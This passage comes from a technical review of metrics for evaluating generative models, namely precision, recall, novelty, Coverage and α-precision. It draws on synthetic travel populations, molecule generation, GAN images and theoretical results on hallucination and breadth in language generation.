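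In a small table, a generator can recover every sampling zero without learning how the attributes are related. Garrido and colleagues crossed 99 municipalities of origin with 99 of destination, giving 9,801 cells, of which 325 were sampling zeros. A fully random generator and one that drew each attribute independently from its margin both recovered all 325, but the VAE and the GAN did not.

One can correct for output size if the reference is a complete list. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* (Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues, 2019) uses such a list, GDB-13, which contains about 976 million small molecules. Chemists produced it by enumerating structures of up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms under a set of rules. The researchers trained a network on a random one million of these molecules to write molecules as strings of characters, and then generated two billion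 strings.

By the formula for expected recall, a perfect generator that drew every listed molecule with equal probability would cover 87.1 percent of the list in two billion draws. The trained network covered 68.9 percent, which a perfect generator would reach after about 1.14 billion draws. The network therefore missed about 31 percent of the list, but even a perfect generator would have missed about 13 percent in two billion draws.

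Chance alone does not explain the rest. Arús-Pous and colleagues trained 25 networks on different samples and drew two billion strings from each, 50 billion in all. A perfect generator would need about 21 billion on average to produce every molecule on the list, yet about 5.7 million molecules, or 0.6 percent, never appeared. The molecules that few networks produced tended to have more complex structures, especially more rings, which are hard to write correctly in the string notation.

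The number of records generated can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that 1,000 combinations are equally common in reality. Model A produces only 700 of them and no infeasible records. Model B can produce all 1,000, but half its output is infeasible.

| Records generated | Recall of model A | Recall of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 92% |

Model A leads at first because none of its samples are wasted, but it later runs out of new combinations. Something similar probably explains why, in the Korean curves, the GAN leads at twice the sample size and the VAE leads at 20 times. Kim and Bansal point out that the relevant size depends on the survey. If a survey covers 10 percent of the population, a planner needs to generate only ten times as many people as the survey contains. A recall score therefore means little without the number of generated records,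 and comparisons between models should fix that number, preferably at the size of the population the planner needs.

### What counts as a structural zero

Garrido and colleagues split one survey into parts and treated any generated combination found in neither the training nor the test part as a structural zero. They divided the number of structural zeros by the number of sampling zeros that the model recovered. For 200,000 people generated by their GAN, the ratio was 20 in the table of municipalities and 140 in a seven-attribute table with 830 million cells.

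As attributes are added, a test set of fixed size contains a smaller share of the real combinations, so more generated people are counted as impossible even though their combinations exist in the population. The results therefore don't show that the GAN produces seven times as much nonsense when it has more attributes to fill in. If every person in the country had a unique combination, even a perfect generator would almost never match the test set. The ratio is more useful for comparing models on the same table, provided the table is large enough. A fully random generator's ratio was only 27 percent higher than the GAN's in the table of municipalities, but about 1,700 times as high in the table of seven attributes.

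A hypothetical population reduces this problem by making the reference much larger than the training sample. But the Korean data may still be missing 24.8 percent of the mass, and few regions have the records needed to build one. Even Darsel and colleagues, whose test data covered 23 percent of the Paris region's population, checked pairs of values instead of matching whole records.

Written rules do not depend on a sample. A rule that children under ten have no driving licence is as valid for a survey of 500 people as for a census. But rules are incomplete. GDB-13 is unusual in having both a list of molecules and the rules that produced it, so it is possible to measure how incomplete they are. Arús-Pous and colleagues checked three million of the distinct molecules that their networks had generated outside the list against those rules, and found no violation in 22.7 percent.

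They attribute this to differences in how versions of chemical software interpret some molecules, and to the enumeration discarding some molecules at intermediate stages, which kept any molecules that might have been built from them off the list. They suspect that later filters would have removed most of the unexplained molecules, but could not confirm it. Another 9.4 percent were alternative forms of molecules on the list, which exact matching rejected because the same substance can be drawn in different ways.

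Using rules and matching together gives more information than using either alone. Suppose that 70 percent of a model's output matches the reference and another 10 percent breaks a rule. If the rules are right and the reference has no errors, the true precision lies between 70 and 90 percent. It is better to report the remaining 20 percent as undecided than to call all of it infeasible.

### Estimating the number of combinations

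The missing mass does not determine how many combinations are missing. A missing mass of 12 percent could be spread across fifty fairly rare combinations or fifty thousand extremely rare ones.

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and many of them use an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984. If a sample contains *D* distinct combinations, *f*<sub>1</sub> of them once and *f*<sub>2</sub> of them twice, the estimated total is

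$$\hat S = D + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

With 400 distinct combinations, 120 singletons and 60 that occur twice, the estimate is 400 + 14,400/120 = 520.

The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that each combination's count in the sample follows a Poisson distribution with its own mean λ. The expected number of unseen combinations is the sum of *e*<sup>−λ</sup> over all combinations. The expected number of singletons is the sum of λ*e*<sup>−λ</sup>, and twice the expected number of pairs is the sum of λ²*e*<sup>−λ</sup>. By the inequality, the square of the singleton sum is at most the product of the other two, so the number of unseen combinations is at least *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), apart from sampling error. The estimate is exact when all combinations are equally common and can be far too low when there are many very rare ones.

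The same formula, applied to a model's output, estimates how many combinations the model can produce. A network that samples from a softmax can technically produce all of them, which is 197 million for the Korean attributes. A lower bound that mostly ignores combinations with negligible probability is arguably more useful.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the variety of GAN images by looking for duplicates. Their method relies on the birthday paradox: in a room of only 23 people, two of them probably share a birthday. If a generator has *N* equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate among *s* draws is about

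$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

This passes one half when *s* is about 1.18√*N*. Arora and Zhang use the rounder rule that *N* is about *s*².

Two generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so a computer selected the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and the researchers checked them by eye for near-duplicates. For a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had more than 200,000 images. The duplicated faces were not copies of training images, so the GAN had produced new faces, but too few of them. A different design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which implies about a million distinct faces. The test failed on a VAE because its faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

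Duplicates also appear when a few outputs are very common. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes equally likely outputs. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10 percent of the time and otherwise never repeats. That image will appear at least twice in 20 draws about 61 percent of the time, and the duplicate would suggest a support of only 400 images. They answer that such unevenness is a failure of the GAN. This is reasonable for faces but not for populations, where some combinations really are common. For a table, it is better to compare the number of duplicates in the generated data with the number in a real sample of the same size.

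The support has to be estimated when the full list of valid outputs is too long to write down. In *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database*, Buehler, Javor and Reymond (2026) estimate that their full database would contain 32 trillion molecules, of which they generated 12 billion. If all 32 trillion were equally likely, only about 0.04 percent of a perfect generator's outputs would appear in that sample.

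### Can a model learn both from examples alone?

A survey contains only people who exist, so a model must generate new combinations of attributes without any examples labeled "impossible". Several theorems are about what is possible with only positive examples. Most of them deal with language, where an invalid output is a hallucination, but the distinction between valid and invalid outputs is the same.

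Kalai and Vempala's result connects invalid outputs to the missing mass. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, whose truth one cannot work out from other facts. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, that same share of real text. Under a condition that keeps any one unseen fact from being too probable, they prove that, for at least 99 percent of training sets,

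$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \frac{f_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

The first term is the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen statements. A calibrated model has to give these statements about as much probability as they really have. If it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. For example, if half of the lunch reports in the training data occur only once, about half of the model's lunch reports will be false. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by repeating only facts it has seen, as a planner does by copying the survey.

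Survey attributes are not arbitrary in this sense, since age is a good predictor of whether someone has a licence. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow learnable rules. The Korean GAN's results support this. Among people whose attribute combinations were missing from its training sample, it generated the combinations of more than half. Random guessing could not have done this with the same number of outputs.

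*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers a learner with unlimited data. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one, an infinite set of strings, and it receives random strings from that language. Its goal is to eventually be able to generate every unseen string of the language and nothing else. The paper proves that this is impossible for every list on which a learner cannot eventually identify the true language, which covers most interesting infinite lists. The proof applies to every generator for which one can decide whether it could produce a given string, including any that writes one token at a time.

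Suppose the outputs are integers instead of strings, and the true set is either all the integers or, for some *m*, all the integers from −*m* upwards. The learner can always produce valid numbers by choosing ones larger than a number it has already seen. But if the smallest number so far is −50, it cannot know whether −51 is valid. Going below −50 produces invalid numbers if the true set starts there, while stopping at −50 misses infinitely many valid numbers if the true set is all the integers. Even if a larger sample includes lower numbers, the learner faces the same uncertainty below the new minimum.

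One negative example would be enough to resolve this, because knowing that −51 is invalid leaves the learner with only finitely many candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of languages if it also receives examples of invalid strings. Written rules about impossible people give a planner the same kind of information.

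The impossibility result does not apply directly to a table with fixed categories, because the number of combinations is finite. With enough records, every real combination would appear, and any still absent would be impossible. But surveys never come close to the limit the theorem describes, and at realistic sample sizes a planner is in much the same position as the learner at −50.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026) relax the demand for full breadth in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*. They study a game in which an adversary reveals valid strings one at a time and the generator must, from some point on, produce only new valid ones. If the strings are ranked by importance, some valid generator always achieves a share of one half of the top *n* as *n* grows. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings first.

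An average of this kind can hide large gaps. Deleting *k* + 1 consecutive numbers starting at 2<sup>*k*</sup>, for every *k*, leaves a set that still has density 1, although its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also require good coverage in every large region, and show that for some lists of languages every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they show that any value between zero and one half is the best achievable local coverage in some case. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as embeddings do, there may be no single best generator, because improving coverage for one possible language can reduce it for another.

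*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement that the generator cover the language in good time, and finds strong impossibility results for generators that must avoid invalid strings. It concludes that hallucination makes breadth possible and can be minimised but not eliminated.

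## Counting combinations, people or new combinations

How broad a model's output looks depends on what one counts. The Korean studies calculate recall by counting people. One can instead count each combination once, or count only the combinations missing from the training sample.

Whether recall counts people, combinations or new combinations can change which model scores higher. In Lim and colleagues' example of 100 people in nine combinations, both models have a recall of 70 percent when counting people. When counting combinations, model A has a recall of 44 percent because it generates four, including the largest, and model B has 89 percent because it generates all except the largest. If B also missed one of the ten-person combinations that A generates, its recall would be lower than A's for people (60 percent against 70) but still higher for combinations (78 percent against 44). If the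 training sample contained exactly the four combinations that A generates, A would have produced no new combinations, while B would have produced all five that were missing from the sample.

### The Montreal experiment

In *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026) applied the second and third ways of counting to Montreal's 2018 travel survey. They treated its 162,588 respondents as the whole population and trained their models on a random 1 percent of them. Each person has seven attributes: age group, gender, employment status, household size, number of vehicles, driving licence, and whether the person travelled that day.

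The survey contains 4,282 combinations of these attributes, and the training sample contains 628, or 14.7 percent. The sample has most of the common ones, which together describe 78.2 percent of the people. That leaves 21.8 percent with a combination the models never saw. (Abbasi and colleagues also give the missing share as 11.8 percent, which does not fit their other figure.)

Their baseline is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on the critic. Three variants each add one term to the generator's loss:

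- The inverse gradient penalty (IGP) takes two random inputs and increases the distance between the resulting people relative to the distance between the inputs, up to a cap.
- Latent diversity regularization (LDR) shifts one random input slightly and pushes the two resulting people apart.
- The cross-latent agreement penalty (CLAP) draws two independent inputs and penalises the generator if the resulting people are similar.

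Before this idea was applied to populations, *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) also added a term to the generator's loss to penalise mode collapse directly. None of the three terms refers to feasibility. They only spread the output out, so the realism of the generated people depends on the critic, whereas Kim and Bansal's boundary penalty pulls generated people towards survey respondents.

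### The scores

Let *R* be the set of combinations in the full survey, *G* the set that the model generates, and *U* the part of *R* that is absent from the training sample. Write *r*(*c*) and *g*(*c*) for the numbers of real and generated people with combination *c*, and *N<sub>g</sub>* for the total number generated. Then

$$\text{feasibility} = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{c \in R} g(c), \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|U \cap G|}{|U|}$$

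Feasibility is the same as precision in the Korean studies. Diversity and novelty ignore how often a combination occurs, so Abbasi and colleagues add a "count-aware" version of each:

$$\text{diversity}_w = \frac{\sum_{c \in R} \min(r(c), g(c))}{\sum_{c \in R} r(c)}, \qquad \text{novelty}_w = \frac{\sum_{c \in U} \min(r(c), g(c))}{\sum_{c \in U} r(c)}$$

If 50 real people share a combination, it adds 20 to the sum when the model generates it 20 times and 50 when the model generates it 80 times.

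| Model | Distinct combinations | Feasibility | Diversity | Count-aware diversity | Novelty | Count-aware novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,351 | 0.898 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.479 |
| CLAP | 5,412 | 0.935 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.637 | 0.548 |
| IGP | 6,408 | 0.919 | 0.741 | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.579 |
| LDR | 5,460 | 0.934 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.676 | 0.545 |

All three penalties improve on the baseline in every score, including feasibility. The baseline's diversity and novelty scores imply that it generated only about 540 of the 628 combinations in its training sample, compared with about 593 for IGP.

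The choice between the penalties is less clear. IGP leads CLAP on plain diversity by 0.741 to 0.678, but they tie at 0.684 once frequencies count. Combining feasibility with each of the other scores in an F1 gives different orders:

| Model | F1 with diversity | F1 with count-aware diversity | F1 with count-aware novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.625 |
| CLAP | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.691 |
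| IGP | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.711 |
| LDR | 0.809 | 0.793 | 0.688 |

Each of the three penalties is the best by some measure. IGP ranks first on plain diversity but last of the three on count-aware diversity, where LDR ranks first. CLAP has the lowest SRMSE for tables of one, two and three attributes. Abbasi and colleagues choose IGP because they consider count-aware novelty the most direct test of whether a model recovers sampling zeros. Count-aware novelty is a sensible criterion for generalisation, but it leaves out the 78.2 percent of people whose combinations were in the sample, and a traffic forecast also depends on having the right numbers of those people.

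The differences are also small. With count-aware diversity, the F1 scores of the three penalties are within 0.009 of each other, and Abbasi and colleagues report one score per model, without showing how much scores vary between training runs or samples. The evidence for an advantage over the baseline is stronger, at least for IGP. *Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility*, by the same three researchers earlier in 2026, combined the Montreal survey with census data and found that IGP raised recall from 40.4 to 50.4 percent, with precision almost unchanged at about 81 percent. Neither study tested Kim and Bansal's penalties on the same data.

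### Plain diversity is easy to inflate

The seven attributes allow 27,720 conceivable combinations. A generator that picked every category at random would produce each combination almost six times on average in 162,588 draws. It would therefore recover about 99.7 percent of the real combinations and the same share of the new ones, far more than any of the GANs. Its feasibility would be only about 15 percent, and its count-aware diversity could be no higher.

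A milder version of this can happen in a good model. Even a perfect generator misses many of the combinations that belong to only one person. A model that generates rare combinations somewhat too often misses fewer of them, so it can score higher than the perfect generator on plain diversity.

The F1 with plain diversity also mixes two ways of counting, since feasibility counts people and diversity counts combinations. IGP's output is 91.9 percent feasible when counted by people but only about half feasible when counted by combinations, because some 3,200 of its 6,408 distinct combinations do not occur in the survey. If feasibility also counts combinations, F1 is about 0.63 for LDR, 0.60 for CLAP, 0.59 for IGP and 0.51 for the baseline, so IGP loses its lead even without the use of frequencies.

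### What count-aware diversity measures

Count-aware diversity is stricter, but it isn't purely a measure of diversity. The Montreal models generated as many people as the survey contains. Call that number *N*, and write *P̂*(*c*) = *r*(*c*)/*N* and *Q̂*(*c*) = *g*(*c*)/*N* for the real and generated shares. A combination outside *R* has a real share of zero, so including it in the sum changes nothing. The score is therefore the overlap of the two samples, or one minus their total variation distance:

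$$\text{diversity}_w = \sum_{c} \min\big(\hat P(c), \hat Q(c)\big) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \big|\hat P(c) - \hat Q(c)\big|$$

This makes the score the point at λ = 1 on the two samples' precision-recall curve. Swapping the real and generated data does not change the score, and like the FID, it does not show whether a mode was missed or added.

Count-aware diversity also falls when the model produces infeasible people, because each of them takes the place of a feasible person. If a model generates every real combination but 20 percent of the people it generates are infeasible, its diversity is 1 and its count-aware diversity is at most 0.8. An F1 that combines count-aware diversity with feasibility therefore counts infeasible people twice.

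This matters for the tie between IGP and CLAP. Abbasi and colleagues interpret it as a sign that IGP finds many combinations but is worse at generating them in the right proportions. Both models lose 31.6 points from a perfect score, and one can split that loss into infeasible people and a surplus of feasible ones:

| Model | Infeasible people | Surplus of feasible people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
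| CLAP | 6.5% | 25.1% | 31.6% |
| IGP | 8.1% | 23.5% | 31.6% |
| LDR | 6.6% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

IGP has the smallest surplus of the three. It ties with CLAP because of its infeasible people, so the tie is weak evidence that IGP's proportions are worse. A difference of this size could still be noise.

Chance explains little of the total loss. For a perfect generator, the expected total variation distance is at most ½√(4,282/162,588), or about 0.08, so its count-aware diversity would average at least 0.92. A more useful comparison, with copying the training sample a hundred times, is missing. Copying would give a feasibility of 1 and a count-aware diversity of up to 0.782, with the actual value depending on how well the sample's proportions match the survey's. Without that value, one can't say whether any of the GANs beats copying on this score.

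Count-aware novelty depends less on feasibility. A model could get a perfect score if 21.8 percent of its output were the new combinations in the right numbers and the rest were impossible people. Count-aware novelty therefore needs to be reported with feasibility, and here combining the two in an F1 score does not count the same error twice.

### New records as a share of the output

*Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility* argues that Kim and Bansal's recall can overstate generalisation, since much of what it counts resembles the training data. It proposes measuring novelty as the share of generated people who are outside the training sample but inside the population. In the later Montreal study, novelty is instead a share of the real combinations that were missing.

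Research on quantum generative models had already separated the two. These models produce strings of zeros and ones, and a rule determines which strings are valid. *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models* (2022) defines "rate" as the share of all outputs that are new and valid, "fidelity" as the share of new outputs that are valid, and "coverage" as the share of the unseen valid strings that the model finds. Coverage, unlike rate and fidelity, depends on how many strings one generates, so *Application-Oriented Benchmarking of Quantum Generative Learning Using QUARK* (2023) divides it by the value expected from a perfectly fitted model.

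A model with a high rate may still produce few new combinations. If it repeatedly generates one unseen but feasible kind of person, its rate is 100 percent even though its coverage is close to zero.

*"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization* (2026) shows that two models can both reach the exact minimum of a training loss and still cover different shares of the unseen valid strings, if the loss compares only a limited set of moments (averages computed from the data). The paper reports coverage alone only when the model's design rules out invalid strings. Otherwise, it also reports the share of the output that is valid.

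Novelty is not very informative unless outputs must also be valid. *Black box behavioural modelling* (2025) trained models on 59,265 one-day activity diaries from Britain's National Travel Survey and measured the share of generated schedules that were not in the real data. All four models scored between 0.968 and 0.970. A schedule records how long each activity lasts, so almost any small change makes it new, and a model that produced noise would score at least as high. The share of schedules that were unique within the output was more informative. It was 0.503 for a model that always gives the same schedule to people with the same characteristics and 0.967 for the proposed VAE.

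Both shares depend on how they are measured. *Synthesising Activity Participations and Scheduling with Deep Generative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps all samples the same size because uniqueness changes with sample size. It compares schedules to the minute, which puts models that work in ten-minute steps at a disadvantage on novelty.

### Fragments of trip chains

Abbasi and colleagues also gave each generated person a day of trips. A second network generates the trips in order, using the person's attributes and earlier trips to produce each trip's departure time, purpose and means of transport. The researchers tested two designs, a Transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network for sequences) with an attention layer.

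They scored the trips by n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive entries. A fragment is feasible if it occurs in the full survey, and diversity is the share of the survey's fragments that the model generates. For fragments of three trips, with CLAP supplying the people, the results were:

| Entries | Different fragments in the survey | LSTM diversity | LSTM feasibility | Transformer diversity | Transformer feasibility |
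|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure times | 79 | 0.975 | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.903 |
| Trip purposes | 1,322 | 0.449 | 0.921 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| Means of transport | 875 | 0.728 | 0.849 | 0.688 | 0.960 |

For trip purposes, the Transformer is better on both scores. For means of transport, the LSTM reproduces more of the real fragments but also generates more that don't exist. CLAP with the Transformer has the highest F1 of the eight pairs of models, 0.906, averaged over all three kinds of entry and over fragments of one, two and three trips. This average includes single entries, which nearly every model reproduces perfectly, so it doesn't show that the Transformer misses almost half of the three-trip purpose fragments.

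Feasible fragments do not guarantee a feasible day. Suppose that everyone in the real data travels to work, walks to lunch, walks back to work and travels home. Some take the bus both to and from work, and others drive both ways. A model generates a person whose trips are "bus, walk, walk, drive". The fragments "bus, walk, walk" and "walk, walk, drive" both occur in the real data, so the chain passes a check on three-trip fragments. But the day is infeasible, because the person took the bus to work and left the car at home.

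Four-trip fragments would catch this error, but they would miss it if the day had one more walk in the middle. As with pairwise tables, a constraint can involve more elements than each fragment covers. Short fragments are enough for some rules. For example, comparing each departure time with the previous one fully checks whether the day's trips are in order. Scoring times, purposes and means of transport separately also misses contradictions between them.

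Some checks cover the whole day. Abbasi and colleagues checked that people the GAN marked as not travelling had no trips and that everyone else had at least one. Between 98.3 and 99.8 percent passed. *Black box behavioural modelling* requires each schedule to start and end at home and never to have home, work or education twice in a row. About 98.6 percent of its VAE's schedules had no such repetition and practically all started and ended at home, but neither set of rules would detect the missing car.

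Traffic simulators do have such a rule. Hörl, Balać and Axhausen (2018) explain in *A first look at bridging discrete choice modeling and agent-based microsimulation* that the simulator MATSim allows a car only where an earlier trip has brought it. Their own method lists every possible sequence of means of transport for a person's day and discards those that break this rule. Four trips with four means of transport give only 256 sequences, so the check takes little computation if the start and end of each trip are known.

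Abbasi and colleagues do not report the share of complete chains that are feasible. With CLAP and the LSTM, the generated population has 6,058 different sequences of purposes, close to the survey's 6,389, but two sets of similar size can still have few sequences in common. The ten most frequent sequences have similar shares in the generated population and the survey, which suggests that ordinary days are reproduced well but gives little evidence about rare ones.

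## Nearest-neighbour estimates and their trouble with outliers

Looking up generated records in a list of real ones only works if records repeat. If a travel survey recorded incomes to the cent and commutes to the metre, almost every respondent would be unique and nothing would match. Sorting the values into bins restores matches, but the score then depends on the bin width.

Images have the same problem, and measuring pixel distance does not solve it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that shifting a picture by one pixel can put it far from the original, although the two look identical. Researchers therefore compare embeddings and count a generated image as realistic if it lies close enough to a real one, which requires a rule for what counts as close enough.

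### Balls around the data

The rule in common use comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, by Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who take the distance from the spacing of the data. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, and embed them.
2. For each real image, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real images.
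3. Draw a ball with that radius around each real image. Together, these nearest-neighbour balls are the estimate of the real support.
4. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one ball.
5. For recall, swap the two sets: draw balls around the generated images and count the real images inside them.

Write *X<sub>i</sub>* for the *N* real points, *Y<sub>j</sub>* for the *M* generated ones, *r<sub>k</sub>* for the distance from a point to its *k*-th neighbour in its own set, and *B*(*x*, *r*) for the ball of radius *r* around *x*. Then

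$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[Y_j \in \bigcup_{i} B\big(X_i, r_k(X_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[X_i \in \bigcup_{j} B\big(Y_j, r_k(Y_j)\big)\Big]$$

The balls are small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. A higher *k* makes every ball larger, which leaves fewer gaps in the estimated support but includes more space outside the true support. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose *k* = 3 after trying several data sets, and *ROMS-IMLE* still used that value in 2026.

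Kynkäänniemi and colleagues developed the nearest-neighbour method partly because clustering had given them wrong results. They tested both methods on StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces, using truncation, which restricts the generator's random inputs to a region near their average. Truncation makes the faces look better but less varied. The nearest-neighbour estimate correctly gave a heavily truncated model high precision and low recall. The clustering method of Sajjadi and colleagues gave the same model the lowest precision of the four versions tested, below even a version that produced almost only broken faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected that truncation packs so many generated images into a small region that some clusters contain no real images.

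### Four points on a line

A small example shows how the algorithm can fail. The real data are the points 0, 1, 2 and 10, the generated data are 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 17, and *k* is 1.

| Real point | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 5 and 17 |

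Every generated point is in a ball, so precision is 1. But 5 is three units from the nearest real point and 17 is seven units away, while the real points 0, 1 and 2 are spaced one unit apart. Both generated points fall inside the ball around the real point at 10, which is an outlier. Its nearest neighbour is eight units away, so its ball covers more of the line than the other three balls combined.

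Recall is also 1. The balls around the generated points have radii of 1, 1, 3.5 and 12, and the last one reaches from 5 to 29, which includes the real point at 10. Moving the output at 17 further away, even to 1,000, would not lower recall, because its ball would grow and still reach back to 5. A model can therefore improve its recall by producing a few outliers. *VideoMDM* (2026), a paper on generating human movement, raises this objection and replaces recall with a version that draws the balls around the real data.

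Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argued that the large balls matter little when scoring a whole population of images, because few generated images are likely to land in such sparse regions, but they considered the problem serious when scoring a single image. Their "realism score" for an image divides the radius of each real point's ball by the distance from that point to the image, and takes the highest result. A score of at least 1 means that the image is in a ball. They discard the half of the balls with the largest radii for this score, but not for precision and recall. In the example, this would lower the score of the output at 17 from 8/7, or about 1.14, to below 0.07.

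One of their own experiments showed a related effect on recall. They replaced a random part of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, which made many of the outputs identical. Recall rose slightly, although the outputs had become less varied. They attribute the rise to the way the support is estimated, because the balls grow when fewer distinct samples fill the space.

### Density and Coverage

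Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements, both of which use only the balls around the real data:

$$\text{Density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[Y_j \in B(X_i, r_k(X_i))\big], \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } Y_j \in B(X_i, r_k(X_i))\big]$$

Density replaces precision. It counts how many real points' balls contain each generated point and divides by *k*. An output in a crowded region lies in many balls, while one that lies only in an outlier's ball adds just 1/*k* to the sum. Coverage replaces recall and is the share of real points with at least one generated point in their ball. Because it uses only balls around real points, an outlying output cannot inflate it by having a large ball. The balls also need to be computed only once per data set, rather than for every model.

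In the example, the generated points lie in 2, 2, 1 and 1 balls, so Density is 6/4 = 1.5. Coverage is 1 because no ball is empty. Density's protection against outliers has no effect at *k* = 1, because each ball that contains an output adds 1/*k*, which is then a full point. With *k* = 2, the bad outputs at 5 and 17 add only a half each, but the good outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 add 1.5 and 2, which is enough to keep Density above 1, at 1.125.

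An advantage of these scores is that one can calculate what a perfect model would get. If both sets come from the same continuous distribution, a generated point lies in *k* balls on average, so the expected Density is 1. For Coverage, start at a real point and list all the others, real and generated, in order of distance. The ball is empty of generated points only if the first *k* on the list are all real. With large samples of equal size, each entry is equally likely to be real or generated, which gives

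$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Coverage}] \to 1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

Naeem and colleagues chose *k* = 5 and 10,000 points in each set, which gives a perfect model an average Coverage of 0.969. This average does not depend on the kind of data or the number of dimensions. No such formula exists for precision and recall, whose values for a perfect model vary with the data. In the four-point example, a perfect model would average a Coverage of only 4/7, which is lower than the flawed model's score.

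They used images from StyleGAN to test how outliers affect the metrics. They ranked the generated images by distance to their *k*-th nearest neighbour, removed the most isolated eleventh, and then gradually put them back. Many of these isolated images were distorted. Adding them back raised recall by more than 11 percent on celebrity faces and more than 15 percent on bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2 percent.

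Coverage also responded better to mode dropping. Naeem and colleagues used two sets of handwritten digits and gradually replaced the other digits in the second set with zeros. Recall hardly changed until zeros made up more than 90 percent of that set, but Coverage fell steadily. Recall changed so little because of the one-in-a-billion problem. A few remaining sevens, for example, are enough to keep the real sevens inside the estimated support. Coverage depends on how many sevens remain, because a few cannot fall inside the small balls around all the real ones.

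Coverage is still lenient. In the four-point example, a model that produced only the values 1 and 5 would have a Coverage of 1, because the point at 1 lies in three of the balls and the point at 5 lies in the fourth.

### α-precision and β-recall

Another approach leaves outliers out of the support. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) defines the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that contains a share α of its probability. With α = 0.9, it contains the most typical 90 percent of the data. α-precision is the share of generated data in the α-support of the real distribution, and β-recall is the share of real data in the β-support of the generated distribution. When α = β = 1, these are the ordinary precision and recall computed on the full supports.

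Letting α run from 0 to 1 gives a curve. A perfect model has an α-precision of exactly α everywhere, since 90 percent of its output should be as typical as the most typical 90 percent of the real data. A higher value is also an error, because it means that the model produces too many typical records. Alaa and colleagues summarise the curve by its distance from the diagonal:

$$IP_\alpha = 1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\, d\alpha$$

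where *P*<sub>α</sub> is the α-precision. They do the same for β-recall.

Alaa and colleagues prove that both curves follow the diagonal only if the two distributions are identical. To see why for densities with no flat stretches, suppose that every α-support of the real data contains a share α of the generated data. Then the logarithm of the real density has the same average over real and generated records. If the β-recall curve also follows the diagonal, the same holds for the logarithm of the generated density. The Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions then sum to zero, so the distributions are equal.

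Wrong frequencies therefore affect these scores but not the support scores. The paper gives the example of a model that generates pictures of every cat breed in the data, but mostly of caracals, which are rare in the data. Its support precision and recall are both 1, while its α-precision and β-recall curves are far from the diagonal.

The smallest region is hard to find, so Alaa and colleagues train a network to embed the real data in as small a sphere as possible, with typical records near the centre. The α-support is a ball around the centre that contains a share α of the real records. For β-recall, they take the generated points within a similar ball around the generated data's own centre, and check whether each real point's nearest-neighbour ball contains any of them. At β = 1, this estimate equals Coverage.

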